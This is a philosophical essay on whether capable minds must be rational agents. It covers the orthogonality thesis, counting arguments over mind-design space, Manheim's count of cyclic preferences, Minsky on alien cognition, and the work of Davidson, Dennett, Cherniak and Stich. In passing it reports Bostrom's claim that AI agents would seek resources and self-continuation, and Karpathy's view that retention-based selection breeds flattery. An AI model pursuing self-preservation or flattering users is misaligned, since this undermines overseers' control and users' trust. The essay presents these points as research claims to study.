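# Whether rationality and agent-like behaviour are universal across possible minds

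## What is being asked when we ask whether rationality is universal?

Philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers disagree about how much very different kinds of minds must have in common. One proposal is that they share rationality: any sufficiently capable mind will choose sensible means to its ends, whatever it is made of and wherever it came from. A related proposal is that they share agency, so that any capable mind will behave as though it is pursuing goals. Both proposals apply to far more than people and animals. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Shanahan (2018) borrows the title phrase from the philosopher Aaron Sloman and includes in that space extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

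How far to believe either proposal matters most when we know little else about a mind. Suppose a predictor knows only that an unknown mind is highly capable, and has to say what it will do. The essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes two situations in which this kind of knowledge is surprisingly useful. An amateur watching chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster cannot predict either player's moves, and would guess the same move for both in any given position, but can still predict that Kasparov will win. Likewise, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn, but can confidently predict that the car will arrive at the airport.

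Both predictions depend on knowing the person's goal as well as their skill. The visitor has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city. If Kasparov were secretly trying to lose, the same skill would make his defeat almost certain. Our predictor doesn't know what the unknown mind's goal is, or even whether it has one.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) lists three ways people might predict the behaviour of a mind far more intelligent than they are. If its designers were competent, it will pursue the goal they meant it to have. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may keep human motives. And some things are useful for almost any goal, so a competent agent will probably seek them. Someone who knows nothing about the mind's designers or origins can use only the third argument, which assumes that the mind has goals and is good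 at pursuing them. The question of universality is whether a mind's capability alone justifies that assumption.

### The basic terms

A mind, in the broad sense this question needs, is any system that takes in information and uses it to behave flexibly or solve problems. A dog that finds a gate shut and goes around by the hedge has a mind in this sense, whether or not it is conscious. The boundary between minds and other systems is blurred, and perhaps not worth sharpening. According to a passage by the science writer Philip Ball, reprinted in Mind Matters (2022), Sloman called it fruitless to divide the world into things with and without the essence of mind. He expected a richly structured space with many extremes, and Ball puts thermostats and engine speed controllers at its simple end.

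A mind is capable if it succeeds at a wide range of difficult tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A ship's engineer who can mend a pump, treat a burn and work out a new course when the instruments fail is capable, but a pocket calculator is not, even though it beats any engineer at long division. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which makes every highly intelligent mind good at choosing means by definition. Judging capability only by results leaves open whether a mind could succeed in some other way.

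Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to whatever ends one has. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no steps to quit.

Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence, and belief in astrology is a standard example of failing to do so. Coherence, by contrast, is the absence of conflict among a mind's own attitudes. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a person who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. This person is incoherent whether or not the shopping is a good idea. Someone who believes in astrology may have no such internal conflict.

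A person can have one of these qualities and lack another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. When she reaches for the tonic, her intention fits her desire and her belief, so she is coherent even though she is about to drink petrol. If the bottle is labelled as gin, she may also have good evidence for her mistaken belief. Capability requires more than coherence and good evidence. To succeed at difficult tasks, a mind needs means that work, so at least where it relies on beliefs, most of the relevant ones must be true.

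Coherence is therefore the easiest of these standards to apply to a stranger and the least informative by itself. Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that if someone intends to go to medical school, believes the entrance exam is necessary and does not intend to take it, an observer can tell that they are incoherent. The observer doesn't need to know the applicant's grades or finances. But an observer who learns only that the applicant is coherent cannot tell whether they will take the exam or give up medicine.

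### Being rational and being an agent

An agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained by its having goals and choosing actions because they serve those goals. The friend driving to the airport is an example: if roadworks close one street, she takes another and still arrives. The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned this everyday kind of explanation into a procedure, which he called the intentional stance. One treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. One then predicts that it will act to further those wants in the light of those beliefs. Dennett contrasts this with predicting from a thing's material and the laws of physics (the physical stance) and predicting from its intended function (the design stance).

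The design stance is enough to predict what a calculator will do. Anyone who types 7 × 8 expects 56, and adding that the calculator wants to display the right product does not improve the prediction. Dennett makes the same point with a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, which would predict that it stays put, but we could already predict that without the belief or the desire. Still, the calculator's answers do not contradict one another, and they serve the user's ends very well. In that limited sense it meets a standard of rationality, although it has no ends of its own.

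A chess program, by contrast, is easier to predict when treated as trying to win. A typical position allows many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and an opponent who treats the program this way can discard the rest. The opponent can foresee, for instance, that the program will not take a knight if that would mean losing a rook. Few opponents could predict this by studying the circuitry. So the program is an agent, but only within chess, because nothing else it does calls for an explanation in terms of goals.

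People are agents across the whole of their lives, though they are much less reliable than a chess program at chess or a calculator at arithmetic. Dennett says explicitly that nobody is perfectly rational. People forget and tire, and some seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves. He concedes that in such cases we cannot use the intentional stance to reach a stable account of what the person believes. A person is still more of an agent than a chess program, and a calculator can be flawless without being an agent in any useful sense.

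Agency also comes in degrees. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its internal states are about heat. Dennett imagines adding an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear to hear complaints, enough knowledge of geography to infer that it is cold when told it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do and strengthens the case for crediting it with beliefs about this particular room. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this idea to AI, recommending that people ask how much sense it makes to consider a system as an agent instead of debating whether it will "be" one.

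If agency depends on which explanation helps, then whether something is an agent may seem to depend only on who is observing it. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with an objection along these lines. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every human movement from the particles up, without any use for beliefs or goals, so people might not be agents from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replies that these Martians could foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but would miss the fact that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. The success of the stance is a matter of fact, even though observers are free to choose whether to adopt it.

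The reply is a good one, but it sets a low threshold for agency. Dennett is happy to apply the stance to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about blossoming, and even to lightning. By that standard, almost everything is an agent, and the universality of agency is hardly worth disputing. The proposal becomes interesting when it concerns how reliably, and over how wide a range of situations, a capable mind's behaviour fits a stable set of goals.

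### Shared means and shared ends

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. So even if rationality is universal, intelligent minds need not want the same things. A highly intelligent AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence. The thesis also concerns only which combinations are possible, not how hard it would be to give a system any particular goal.

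Bostrom gives three replies to the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is worth wanting and come to want it. First, if David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, no discovery could by itself make the mind want something new. Second, even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough standing desire might override whatever the mind had discovered. Third, a mind might plan superbly without ever forming beliefs about what is worth wanting.

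These answers work because Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from a fuller notion of rationality that covers ends as well as means. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could still plan impeccably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. According to theories that tie reasons to what is really valuable, he ought not to intend to press it. He may press it anyway, so anyone trying to predict his behaviour needs the narrower notion of rationality, which covers only means.

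Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can still expect very different minds to behave alike. A surgeon and a burglar have different goals, but both would like a reliable car and accurate information. Bostrom argues that many artificial agents would similarly seek resources and their own continued existence as means to whatever else they wanted. One can also accept that goals vary almost without limit but doubt that means converge, for example because different goals may require quite different resources. And since the orthogonality thesis is about intelligent agents, it gives no reason to think that every capable system is an agent.

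### Four claims about universality

People who call rationality universal may have any of four claims in mind.

- The definitional claim: every mind is rational, because nothing thoroughly irrational would count as a mind.
- The counting claim: most possible minds are rational, as a matter of number.
- The selection claim: evolution, training, design and competition push capable minds towards rationality.
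- The engineering claim: the AI systems that people will in fact build will be rational agents.

The definitional claim can be true but useless for predicting what capable systems will be like. Suppose philosophers agree that nothing is a mind unless its beliefs and choices mostly make sense. A laboratory could still build something that solves hard problems but fails their test. The philosophers wouldn't call it a mind, but it would still be capable, so the engineering claim could be false even though the definitional claim was true. Conversely, a looser definition might count some thoroughly muddled systems as minds, which would make the definitional claim false. The engineering claim could still be true if selection kept muddled minds from being among the capable ones.

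How common rational minds are among possible minds is also a separate question from how common they are among the minds that a selection process lets through. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet nearly every string in a newspaper belongs to a sentence, because writers and editors leave out the rest. In the same way, rational minds could be a tiny minority of possible minds and a large majority of those selected. Conversely, even if most possible minds were thoroughly rational, a process that favoured low resource use might select the exceptions. Selection favours thinking only where its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

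The selection claim describes a tendency, which may be weak. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways a mind might be pushed towards coherence. It may notice and repair conflicts among its own preferences, its makers or whatever process selects it may favour less conflicted versions, or it may lose out to coherent rivals. Grace calls this pressure a force but says nobody knows how strong it is, noting that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. A summary page from the same research group, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), adds that the pressure towards goal-directed behaviour arises in systems that are already at least minimally goal-directed. The pressure might therefore have little effect on a system with nothing like preferences.

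The selection claim could therefore be true and the engineering claim false, if the selection pressure was real but slight and customers mostly paid for narrow tools. The engineering claim could also be true without the selection claim. Companies might build rational agents because buyers at one moment in history want assistants that run errands, which would have no bearing on what evolves on other planets. Counting possible minds does not settle the matter either, since builders do not pick designs at random.

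The definitional, counting and selection claims about rationality each have a counterpart about agency, and one may be true when the other is false. For example, decades of commercial competition made calculators cheaper and faster without giving them goals. The engineering claim already covers both rationality and agency, so it is false if people build systems that reason well but have no goals.

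Which claim is useful to the predictor depends on where the unknown mind came from. The counting claim applies to a program drawn at random from all possible programs. The selection claim applies to the sender of a radio signal from another star, because the sender is presumably a product of evolution and competition. The engineering claim matters most for next year's model from an AI company, and in that case the predictor can also examine this year's models. The definitional claim helps in these cases only after someone has established that the system meets the definition, which usually means watching what it does.

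## Are most possible minds rational?

Saying that most possible minds are rational requires some idea of what the possible minds are. Sloman sketched one in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). Ball (2022) quotes Sloman's observation that there is "not just one sort of mind": infants differ from adults, mice differ from chimpanzees, and two identical computers differ once they run different programs. Sloman proposed to describe each sort of mind by what it can and cannot do, and then to explain where those abilities come from. He expected the space to be richly structured, with many sharp breaks between kinds of mind. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman adds that the space of possible artificial designs is even larger than the space of biological ones, because it is less constrained.

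Sloman used the space of possible minds to compare minds, whereas the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, used it to make an argument about numbers. He draws a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot. The region around the dot contains minds that may be much smarter than people but are still recognisably people. The next region contains whatever those minds might grow into, and all other minds lie beyond it. He writes that any two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia.

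Yudkowsky then considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits (0s or 1s) or less. There are roughly two to the trillionth power such specifications, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim that all these minds share some trait therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that the trait appears in at least one of them has as many chances to be true. He concludes that people should resist saying that all minds do something or that none do.

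Counting every string of a trillion bits overstates the number of possible minds, because most of those strings specify nothing that anyone would call a mind. A more serious problem is that the chances of different minds lacking a trait are not independent. If each mind had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of lacking it, there would almost certainly be an exception. But a large number of cases doesn't by itself guarantee an exception. There are infinitely many multiples of four, and all of them are even because being a multiple of four guarantees being even.

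A reader's comment on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* gives an example from computing. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, so no mind with a trillion-bit specification can either, even though there are two to the trillionth such specifications. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky's argument is convincing only when a trait depends on one particular bit of the specification.

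Rationality may follow from capability rather than vary independently, like a single bit in a mind's design. If nothing could succeed at a wide range of difficult tasks without choosing effective means, then every capable mind would choose effective means, however many such minds there were. One commenter similarly objects that increasingly general intelligences would all have to approximate the same theory of good decisions. Yudkowsky leaves room for this, since he says only that the space of possible minds contains a mind with almost any logically consistent property. Counting bits therefore cannot settle whether rationality is universal among capable minds, because that depends on whether a mind can consistently be both capable and irrational.

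In a companion essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky describes how to construct exceptions. If a certain transistor in a mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument, an engineer could build a near copy with a trapdoor under that transistor, from which a little grey man climbs at the right moment and changes the output to −3 volts. The copy would reject the argument, and no law of physics forbids such a mind. One trapdoor might hardly affect the mind's success at anything else, so the example is a good reason to doubt that every capable mind is perfectly rational. But it doesn't show that a mind with many trapdoors could still be capable, or how common such minds are. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later version of the argument, acknowledges that one can still ask which properties most minds have.

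### Manheim's count

*Most Minds are Irrational* (Manheim, 2024) describes a small case in which exact counting is possible. Manheim imagines a shopper who would rather have a candy bar than two dollars, but who will sell a candy bar for one dollar. By trading back and forth, the shopper would empty their bank account and gain nothing, a trap known as a money pump. Manheim assumes that rationality requires, at a minimum, that preferences never run in a circle. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple fails this test.

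Suppose an agent strictly prefers one item to the other in every pair drawn from k items. There are k(k−1)/2 pairs, and each preference can go either way, so there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible patterns. The patterns without cycles are the rankings from best to worst, and there are k! of these (k × (k−1) × … × 1). With three items, six of the eight patterns are rankings, and the other two are cycles that run in opposite directions.

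| Items | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Rational share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | about 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

The share falls so quickly because each new item adds a comparison with every item already there. An eleventh item adds ten pairs, which multiplies the number of patterns by 1,024. But it can go in only eleven places in any existing ranking, so it multiplies the number of rankings by 11. Manheim also considers agents that cannot compare some items. He expects a larger share of those patterns to be rational, though still a tiny one when there are many items.

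The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the share of rational agents only if every pattern is equally likely, as though each agent had tossed a coin for every pair. Manheim himself says people don't choose their preferences at random. He is sure he could find somebody who claimed to prefer an apple to $1,000,000, but he wouldn't believe them. Some simple ways of choosing also rule out cycles. If an agent gives each of ten items a different score and always prefers the item with the higher score, the scores determine all 45 comparisons and its preferences can't form a cycle.

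### What "most" means

Manheim concedes that his result depends on which patterns he counted. He allowed every pattern and found nearly all of them irrational. He could just as easily have counted only rankings, which would have made every agent rational. The phrase "most minds" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure, the mathematical term for a rule that assigns a weight to each part of a collection.

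If we count every possible mind once, neither rational nor irrational minds are in the majority. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats minds as programs and shows that there are infinitely many of them. For example, changing a mind's favourite number from 7 to 8 or 9 gives a different mind each time. A single rational mind therefore has infinitely many rational variants, and a single irrational mind has just as many irrational ones.

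A limit on size, such as Yudkowsky's trillion bits, makes the totals finite again, but the answer still depends on what one counts. Counting patterns of preference gives Manheim's result, but counting programs might not, because many programs can produce the same pattern. Suppose irrelevant data can fill whatever room a program leaves. Shortening the working part by one bit then doubles the number of versions that fit, so designs with short working parts make up most of the count, whether or not they are rational. Manheim also tries a very generous standard that treats whatever a program outputs as its goal. Every program that finishes is then rational, but nobody can compute what fraction of programs finish.

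Another option is to give simpler minds more weight. Yampolskiy suggests measuring a mind's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces its specification (its Kolmogorov complexity), although no general method can compute this. Favouring simpler minds can greatly raise the share that are rational. For example, writing out an arbitrary pattern of preferences among ten items takes 45 bits, but picking out one ranking takes only about 22. If each extra bit halves a pattern's weight, the 3.6 million rankings together weigh about as much as all 35 trillion arbitrary patterns, which raises the rational share from one in ten million to around half.

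That figure is only illustrative. It ignores the bits needed to specify that the agent has a ranking at all, and the number of those bits depends on the programming language. Simplicity also favours regular behaviour of any kind, rational or not. For example, "Always prefer what you do not have" is a very short rule, but an agent that followed it would trade for ever.

For most predictions, it makes more sense to weight minds by how likely some real process is to produce them. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares Yudkowsky's trillion-bit passage to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Evolution can reach a new protein by modifying an existing one instead of drawing one at random. The proteins people use to detect red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. The AI equivalent of a random draw is an untrained neural network,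 which Gyges points out produces nothing or noise.

Gyges mainly criticizes arguments that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and acknowledges that the passage might be meant only to show that strange minds are possible. The passage is still a good reason to avoid claims about "all" possible minds or "none" of them, but it can't be used to predict what people will build.

Repeated selection can also turn a very small minority into a majority. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of agents for every possible pattern of preferences among ten items, so that very few agents have preferences without cycles. If the number of agents with cycles halved each generation relative to the number without, agents without cycles would be in the majority after 24 generations. Real selection may be much weaker than this.

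In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Karpathy contrasts the selection pressures of evolution and AI training. Animals evolved in dangerous surroundings where they had to manage many tasks and could die if they failed at one, which favoured general competence and a drive for self-preservation. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, first learn to imitate human writing. Developers then train them to earn rewards on particular tasks, and increasingly choose between versions by testing which ones keep users coming back. Karpathy thinks choosing them this way encourages flattery. Rational minds could therefore be more common among the products of evolution than among the products of AI training, or less common.

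Manheim, too, suggests counting only minds that some process has optimised. He warns that such a mind will generally do well on the score that guided its training, but that this score may not match what its makers wanted.

### Would aliens have the same ideas?

Minsky (1985), one of the founders of AI research, argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that evolution on any planet would lead intelligent beings to some of the same ideas. He wanted to know whether people could talk with aliens. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, such as those involved in building a spaceship.

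He starts from the premise that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He argues that a mind needs symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage these resources. The idea of an object helps it keep track of space and what fills it, and the idea of a goal helps it decide how to use its time. His second premise, which he calls sparseness, is that certain ideas are much simpler than anything else that could do the same job. Since evolution tends to try simple things first, he concludes that almost every evolving intelligence will come across these ideas before it finds any alternative.

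Minsky's evidence for sparseness comes partly from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They worked through the simplest Turing machines, which are theoretical computers that follow a short list of rules. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one, which is a basic form of counting.

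Minsky adds that arithmetic has no close variants. Someone who tries to leave out the number 4 has to decide what 2 + 2 is. If it is 5, then 5, 7 and 9 all have to be even. Once the system is consistent again, the person has only renamed the ordinary numbers.

The premise about limits is hard to deny, and a limited mind has good reason to group its experience somehow. Minsky points out that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets. A mind that could not group some features into objects would never see the same thing twice, and so could not learn from experience. But limits also push minds away from perfect rationality. Yampolskiy notes that a mind with infinite computing power could try every option, but a limited one has to use shortcuts that give good-enough answers. Two minds with the same resources could take different shortcuts and make different mistakes.

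The case for goals is weaker than the case for objects. Minsky says he sees no way to prove that every intelligent problem-solver must work by making progress towards a goal. His evidence is that nobody had found another method of comparable power, but that may be because people had tried few designs by 1985.

Sparseness is also open to doubt. A few thousand machines of one type make a small sample, and a different way of writing the rules would put different machines at the front of the list. Wolfram points out in *Showing Off to the Universe* that simple rules can easily generate elaborate patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. These patterns are not rival forms of arithmetic, so they don't refute what Minsky says about numbers, but they make it riskier to assume that a search through simple processes will turn up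 only a few ideas.

Minsky discusses only arithmetic in detail, and merely suspects that ideas about objects, causes and goals are similar. Coherent preferences are less rigid than arithmetic. If an agent ranks ten items and we reverse its preference between the best and the worst, its preferences now contain a cycle, but the other 44 are unchanged and it will still choose sensibly between almost any two items. Of the agent's 45 original preferences, 36 would each create a cycle if reversed alone. Each coherent set of preferences is therefore close to many slightly incoherent ones that work nearly as well, and an evolving mind could easily end up with one of those.

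Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak". He thinks they may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He also expects sparseness to fail for complicated things, because they can have many variations. His argument gives some reason to expect that an alien engineer could count, plan ahead and break a problem into parts, but much less reason to expect its preferences to be consistent.

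## Does having a mind at all require being rational?

Minsky's case for shared ideas depends on how evolution searches, but the philosopher Donald Davidson defended a link between mind and reason that would hold however a mind came about. He argued that nothing can have beliefs and desires unless most of what it thinks and does makes sense. If he was right, we can know without surveying possible minds that none with beliefs and desires are thoroughly irrational. This is the most developed form of the definitional claim, but it covers only minds with beliefs and desires, which may be a small part of everything that solves problems flexibly.

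### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson asked how someone can work out what a stranger means without already knowing the stranger's language or opinions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, this question applies to people in line at the supermarket as well as to speakers a researcher meets in the field.

In Davidson's example, a man named Kurt says "Es regnet". An interpreter who knows no German could watch Kurt for several weeks and see when he makes these sounds, what is happening around him and what he does next. But she would face a circular problem, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. To know what the words mean, she would have to know what Kurt believes, and to know what he believes, she would have to know what the words mean.

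Davidson's solution is to fix one of the two by assuming that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true and mostly consistent. He called this assumption the principle of charity. When Kurt says "Es regnet" in the rain, the interpreter guesses that he believes it is raining and is saying so. Lander University's philosophy pages divide the principle into a principle of coherence, by which the interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought, and a principle of correspondence, by which she takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world as she would.

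She can then test her guess against what Kurt does. After saying the words, he picks up an umbrella or brings in the laundry. These actions make sense if he means that it is raining and he wants to keep things dry. If she tries "It is sunny" instead, Kurt is wrong about the weather nearly every time he mentions it, and she has to explain the umbrella. She might suppose that he wants shade, but to explain the laundry she might also have to suppose that he thinks sunshine makes clothes wet. Each explanation requires another strange belief, until very little connects the belief she calls "it is sunny" with the sun.

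Charity allows for mistakes. One morning Kurt says "Es regnet" while a neighbour's sprinkler is hitting his window. The interpreter keeps her translation, because a sensible person could easily make that mistake. Another day, in a fine mist, he says "Es regnet" and "Es regnet nicht" in the same breath. He is more likely to mean that it is barely raining than to believe a contradiction.

In another imagined case, no translation of Kurt's sounds works better than any other. He makes them in all weathers, takes the umbrella to bed, and does nothing that any set of beliefs and desires would lead her to expect. She can't even say that he irrationally believes it is sunny during a storm, because nothing makes this the belief that it is sunny rather than the belief that it is Tuesday. Davidson concludes that such a creature has no beliefs, rational or irrational.

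The argument is most open to challenge at this last step, which moves from what an interpreter can find out to what is really there. Davidson accepted the step because he thought a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a speaker means and believes. In his view, a belief gets its subject from its connections with other beliefs and with the world. Someone can wrongly think that the Nile flows south. But if they also think that the Nile is dry, has no banks and fits in a drawer, it is no longer clear that they are thinking about a river. In a passage quoted in *The Normativity of Intentionality*, Davidson wrote that the psychology of attitudes such as belief "cannot be divorced from" questions about what makes an inference valid or a plan rational.

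### Prediction as the test

Dennett instead links belief to rationality through prediction. On his account, a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent, which he calls taking the intentional stance, predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. He imagines an observer who hears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, checking that her caller will be home within the hour with the boss and asking for a bottle of wine. The observer can predict that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle.

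Like Davidson, Dennett expects most of a believer's beliefs to be true, and he explains the false ones using true ones. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

Dennett and Davidson disagree about what counts as a believer. Dennett applies the intentional stance even to clams. Davidson concluded that only creatures that communicate with others can think, as *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains. A solitary alien that hunted cunningly could therefore be a believer by Dennett's test but not by Davidson's.

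Davidson and Dennett also give prediction different roles. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, notes that Davidson did not think explanations by belief and desire could yield accurate predictions, whereas for Dennett successful prediction is the whole test of whether something has beliefs and desires. Davidson also held that beliefs and desires cause the actions they explain, while Dennett's test requires very little of a system's inner processes. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes two robots that Dennett invented to illustrate this. Both act just as a woman named Mary would, but Ruth has inner processes modelled on Mary's, while Sally computes her responses in a quite different way. Dennett attributes the same beliefs and desires to all three.

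### How much rationality can a finite mind have?

Cherniak argues that philosophers have set the standard of rationality impossibly high. A perfectly rational believer would believe everything that follows from its beliefs. But any claim p implies "p and p", "p and p and p", and so on without end. Most consequences of a belief are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime.

A less extreme ideal would require only that a believer draw the conclusions that would help it get what it wants. No finite mind can manage this either. When Cherniak wrote, mathematicians had spent more than two centuries trying to find out whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Some had wanted to know all their lives, and nobody concluded from their failure that they didn't believe the axioms.

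Hidden contradictions are just as hard to rule out. Suppose a mind has beliefs about 100 separate yes-or-no questions. The most obvious way to check them for consistency is to go through every combination of true and false, of which there are 2^100, or about 10^30. A computer that checked a billion billion combinations per second would need about 40,000 years. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but once beliefs use words like "all" and "some" freely, logicians have proved that no method can settle every case.

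Cherniak adds that extra resources would not remove the problem, because a creature that could use the whole galaxy until the universe ran down would still be finite. A finite creature would also be foolish to try to meet the ideal, since anyone who stopped to check all their beliefs for consistency while a flood was coming would drown.

Yet a believer must draw some conclusions. Cherniak describes a person who does not want to die and who believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that they are standing below the dam. If this person never concludes that the dam will break, and never draws any other useful conclusion from anything they believe, their supposed beliefs make no difference to what they do, and an observer cannot use those beliefs to predict anything. Cherniak therefore requires a believer to attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that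 seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires. It must also avoid enough of the inappropriate ones, because even a creature that moved at random would do something appropriate sooner or later.

Dennett had asked what could determine such a minimum if it was less than perfect rationality. He compared setting one to adding a rule to chess under which a game with no more than k illegal moves is still legal. Cherniak answers that the particular believer's psychology determines it. If a man is thinking both that trumpet music enrages his landlord and that he is playing a trumpet, we expect him to conclude that he is enraging his landlord. We are more forgiving if he believes both things but isn't thinking about one of them at the time.

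That is a good answer for people, because observers already know a lot about which inferences people find easy. Nobody would know this in advance about an alien or a new kind of machine. Cherniak also leaves open whether there is any inference, even the one about the dam, that every believer must be able to make. If there isn't, two minds could both be minimally rational without sharing any inferences.

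Davidson and Dennett would do best to accept Cherniak's lower standard, since their main arguments never required perfect rationality. Kurt's interpreter needed most of his behaviour to make sense, and could allow the sprinkler as an exception. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality but revises downward as the evidence requires, and he asks only that a system reach the conclusions relevant to its present situation. Cherniak still objects to starting from perfect rationality. Physicists can treat gas molecules as perfectly elastic spheres because real molecules come close, but a real person may do no better than chance on a task as hard as Goldbach's conjecture.

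Davidson has more trouble with preferences. In one passage that Cherniak quotes, Davidson asks only for "a large degree of rationality and consistency". In another, he says it is unclear what could convince us that a man, at a single moment, prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. If so, the cycles that Manheim counted would be hard to attribute to anyone. Cherniak thinks this is false, because people often speak and act in ways that inconsistent preferences explain best, and he seems right. A shopper who chooses differently when the options come up in different pairs is odd, but we can easily understand what they prefer each time.

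### Minds that reason differently

Minds can fall short of rationality in ways other than running out of time. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, draws on experiments in which intelligent people repeatedly made the same reasoning mistakes. He argues that we can easily make sense of such mistakes in ordinary talk about beliefs. For example, when a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, she assumes that he isn't very good at sums yet, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat her.

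Stich explains this by saying that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal. He compares two factory employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to halt an operation that leads to an explosion. His data implied danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate if the red light flashes. He sees it flash and does nothing. Both men fail to draw a consequence of what they knew, but we excuse Oscar at once. If Otto says that evacuating never occurred to him, we start looking for a hidden motive, because we cannot imagine making that mistake ourselves.

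The philosopher Richard Grandy's principle of humanity is similar. As Lander University summarises it, we should begin by assuming that another person's beliefs relate to reality much as ours do.

If Stich is right, we could not say what a mind believed if its inferences ran very differently from ours. He accepts this and attributes it to our own parochial way of describing beliefs. If we failed to find beliefs in an alien, that would show how unlike us it was, but it might still be thinking. Dennett's advice to credit a system with the beliefs it ought to have would be little help. Stich asks whether a frog, when a fly passes, ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth.

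Dennett thought the stance would work on creatures from another planet if natural selection had shaped them. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. He cites experiments in which John Garcia and colleagues gave rats distinctively flavoured food and then enough radiation to make them ill. The rats avoided that flavour afterwards, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. If the rats believed the food had made them ill, they were wrong. Stich suspects that wild rats often make the same mistake, since many illnesses don't come from food. The mistake can still help them survive, because avoiding a harmless food usually does a rat little harm, while eating poison a second time may kill it.

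The best reply on Davidson's behalf is that we can recognise a person's mistakes only if we assume that much of what they think and do makes sense. To think that the boy got his sums wrong, the customer has to assume that he knows what coins are, wants to give her change and understands that she has paid. A psychologist who marks an answer wrong assumes that the person read the question and tried to answer it. Systematic error is therefore compatible with a modest principle of charity. Gibson (2010) argues in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* that a mind could contain specialised parts, or modules, irrational enough to challenge the principle. The same reply works here, because we might still identify what such a part was doing from its connections with a mind that otherwise made sense.

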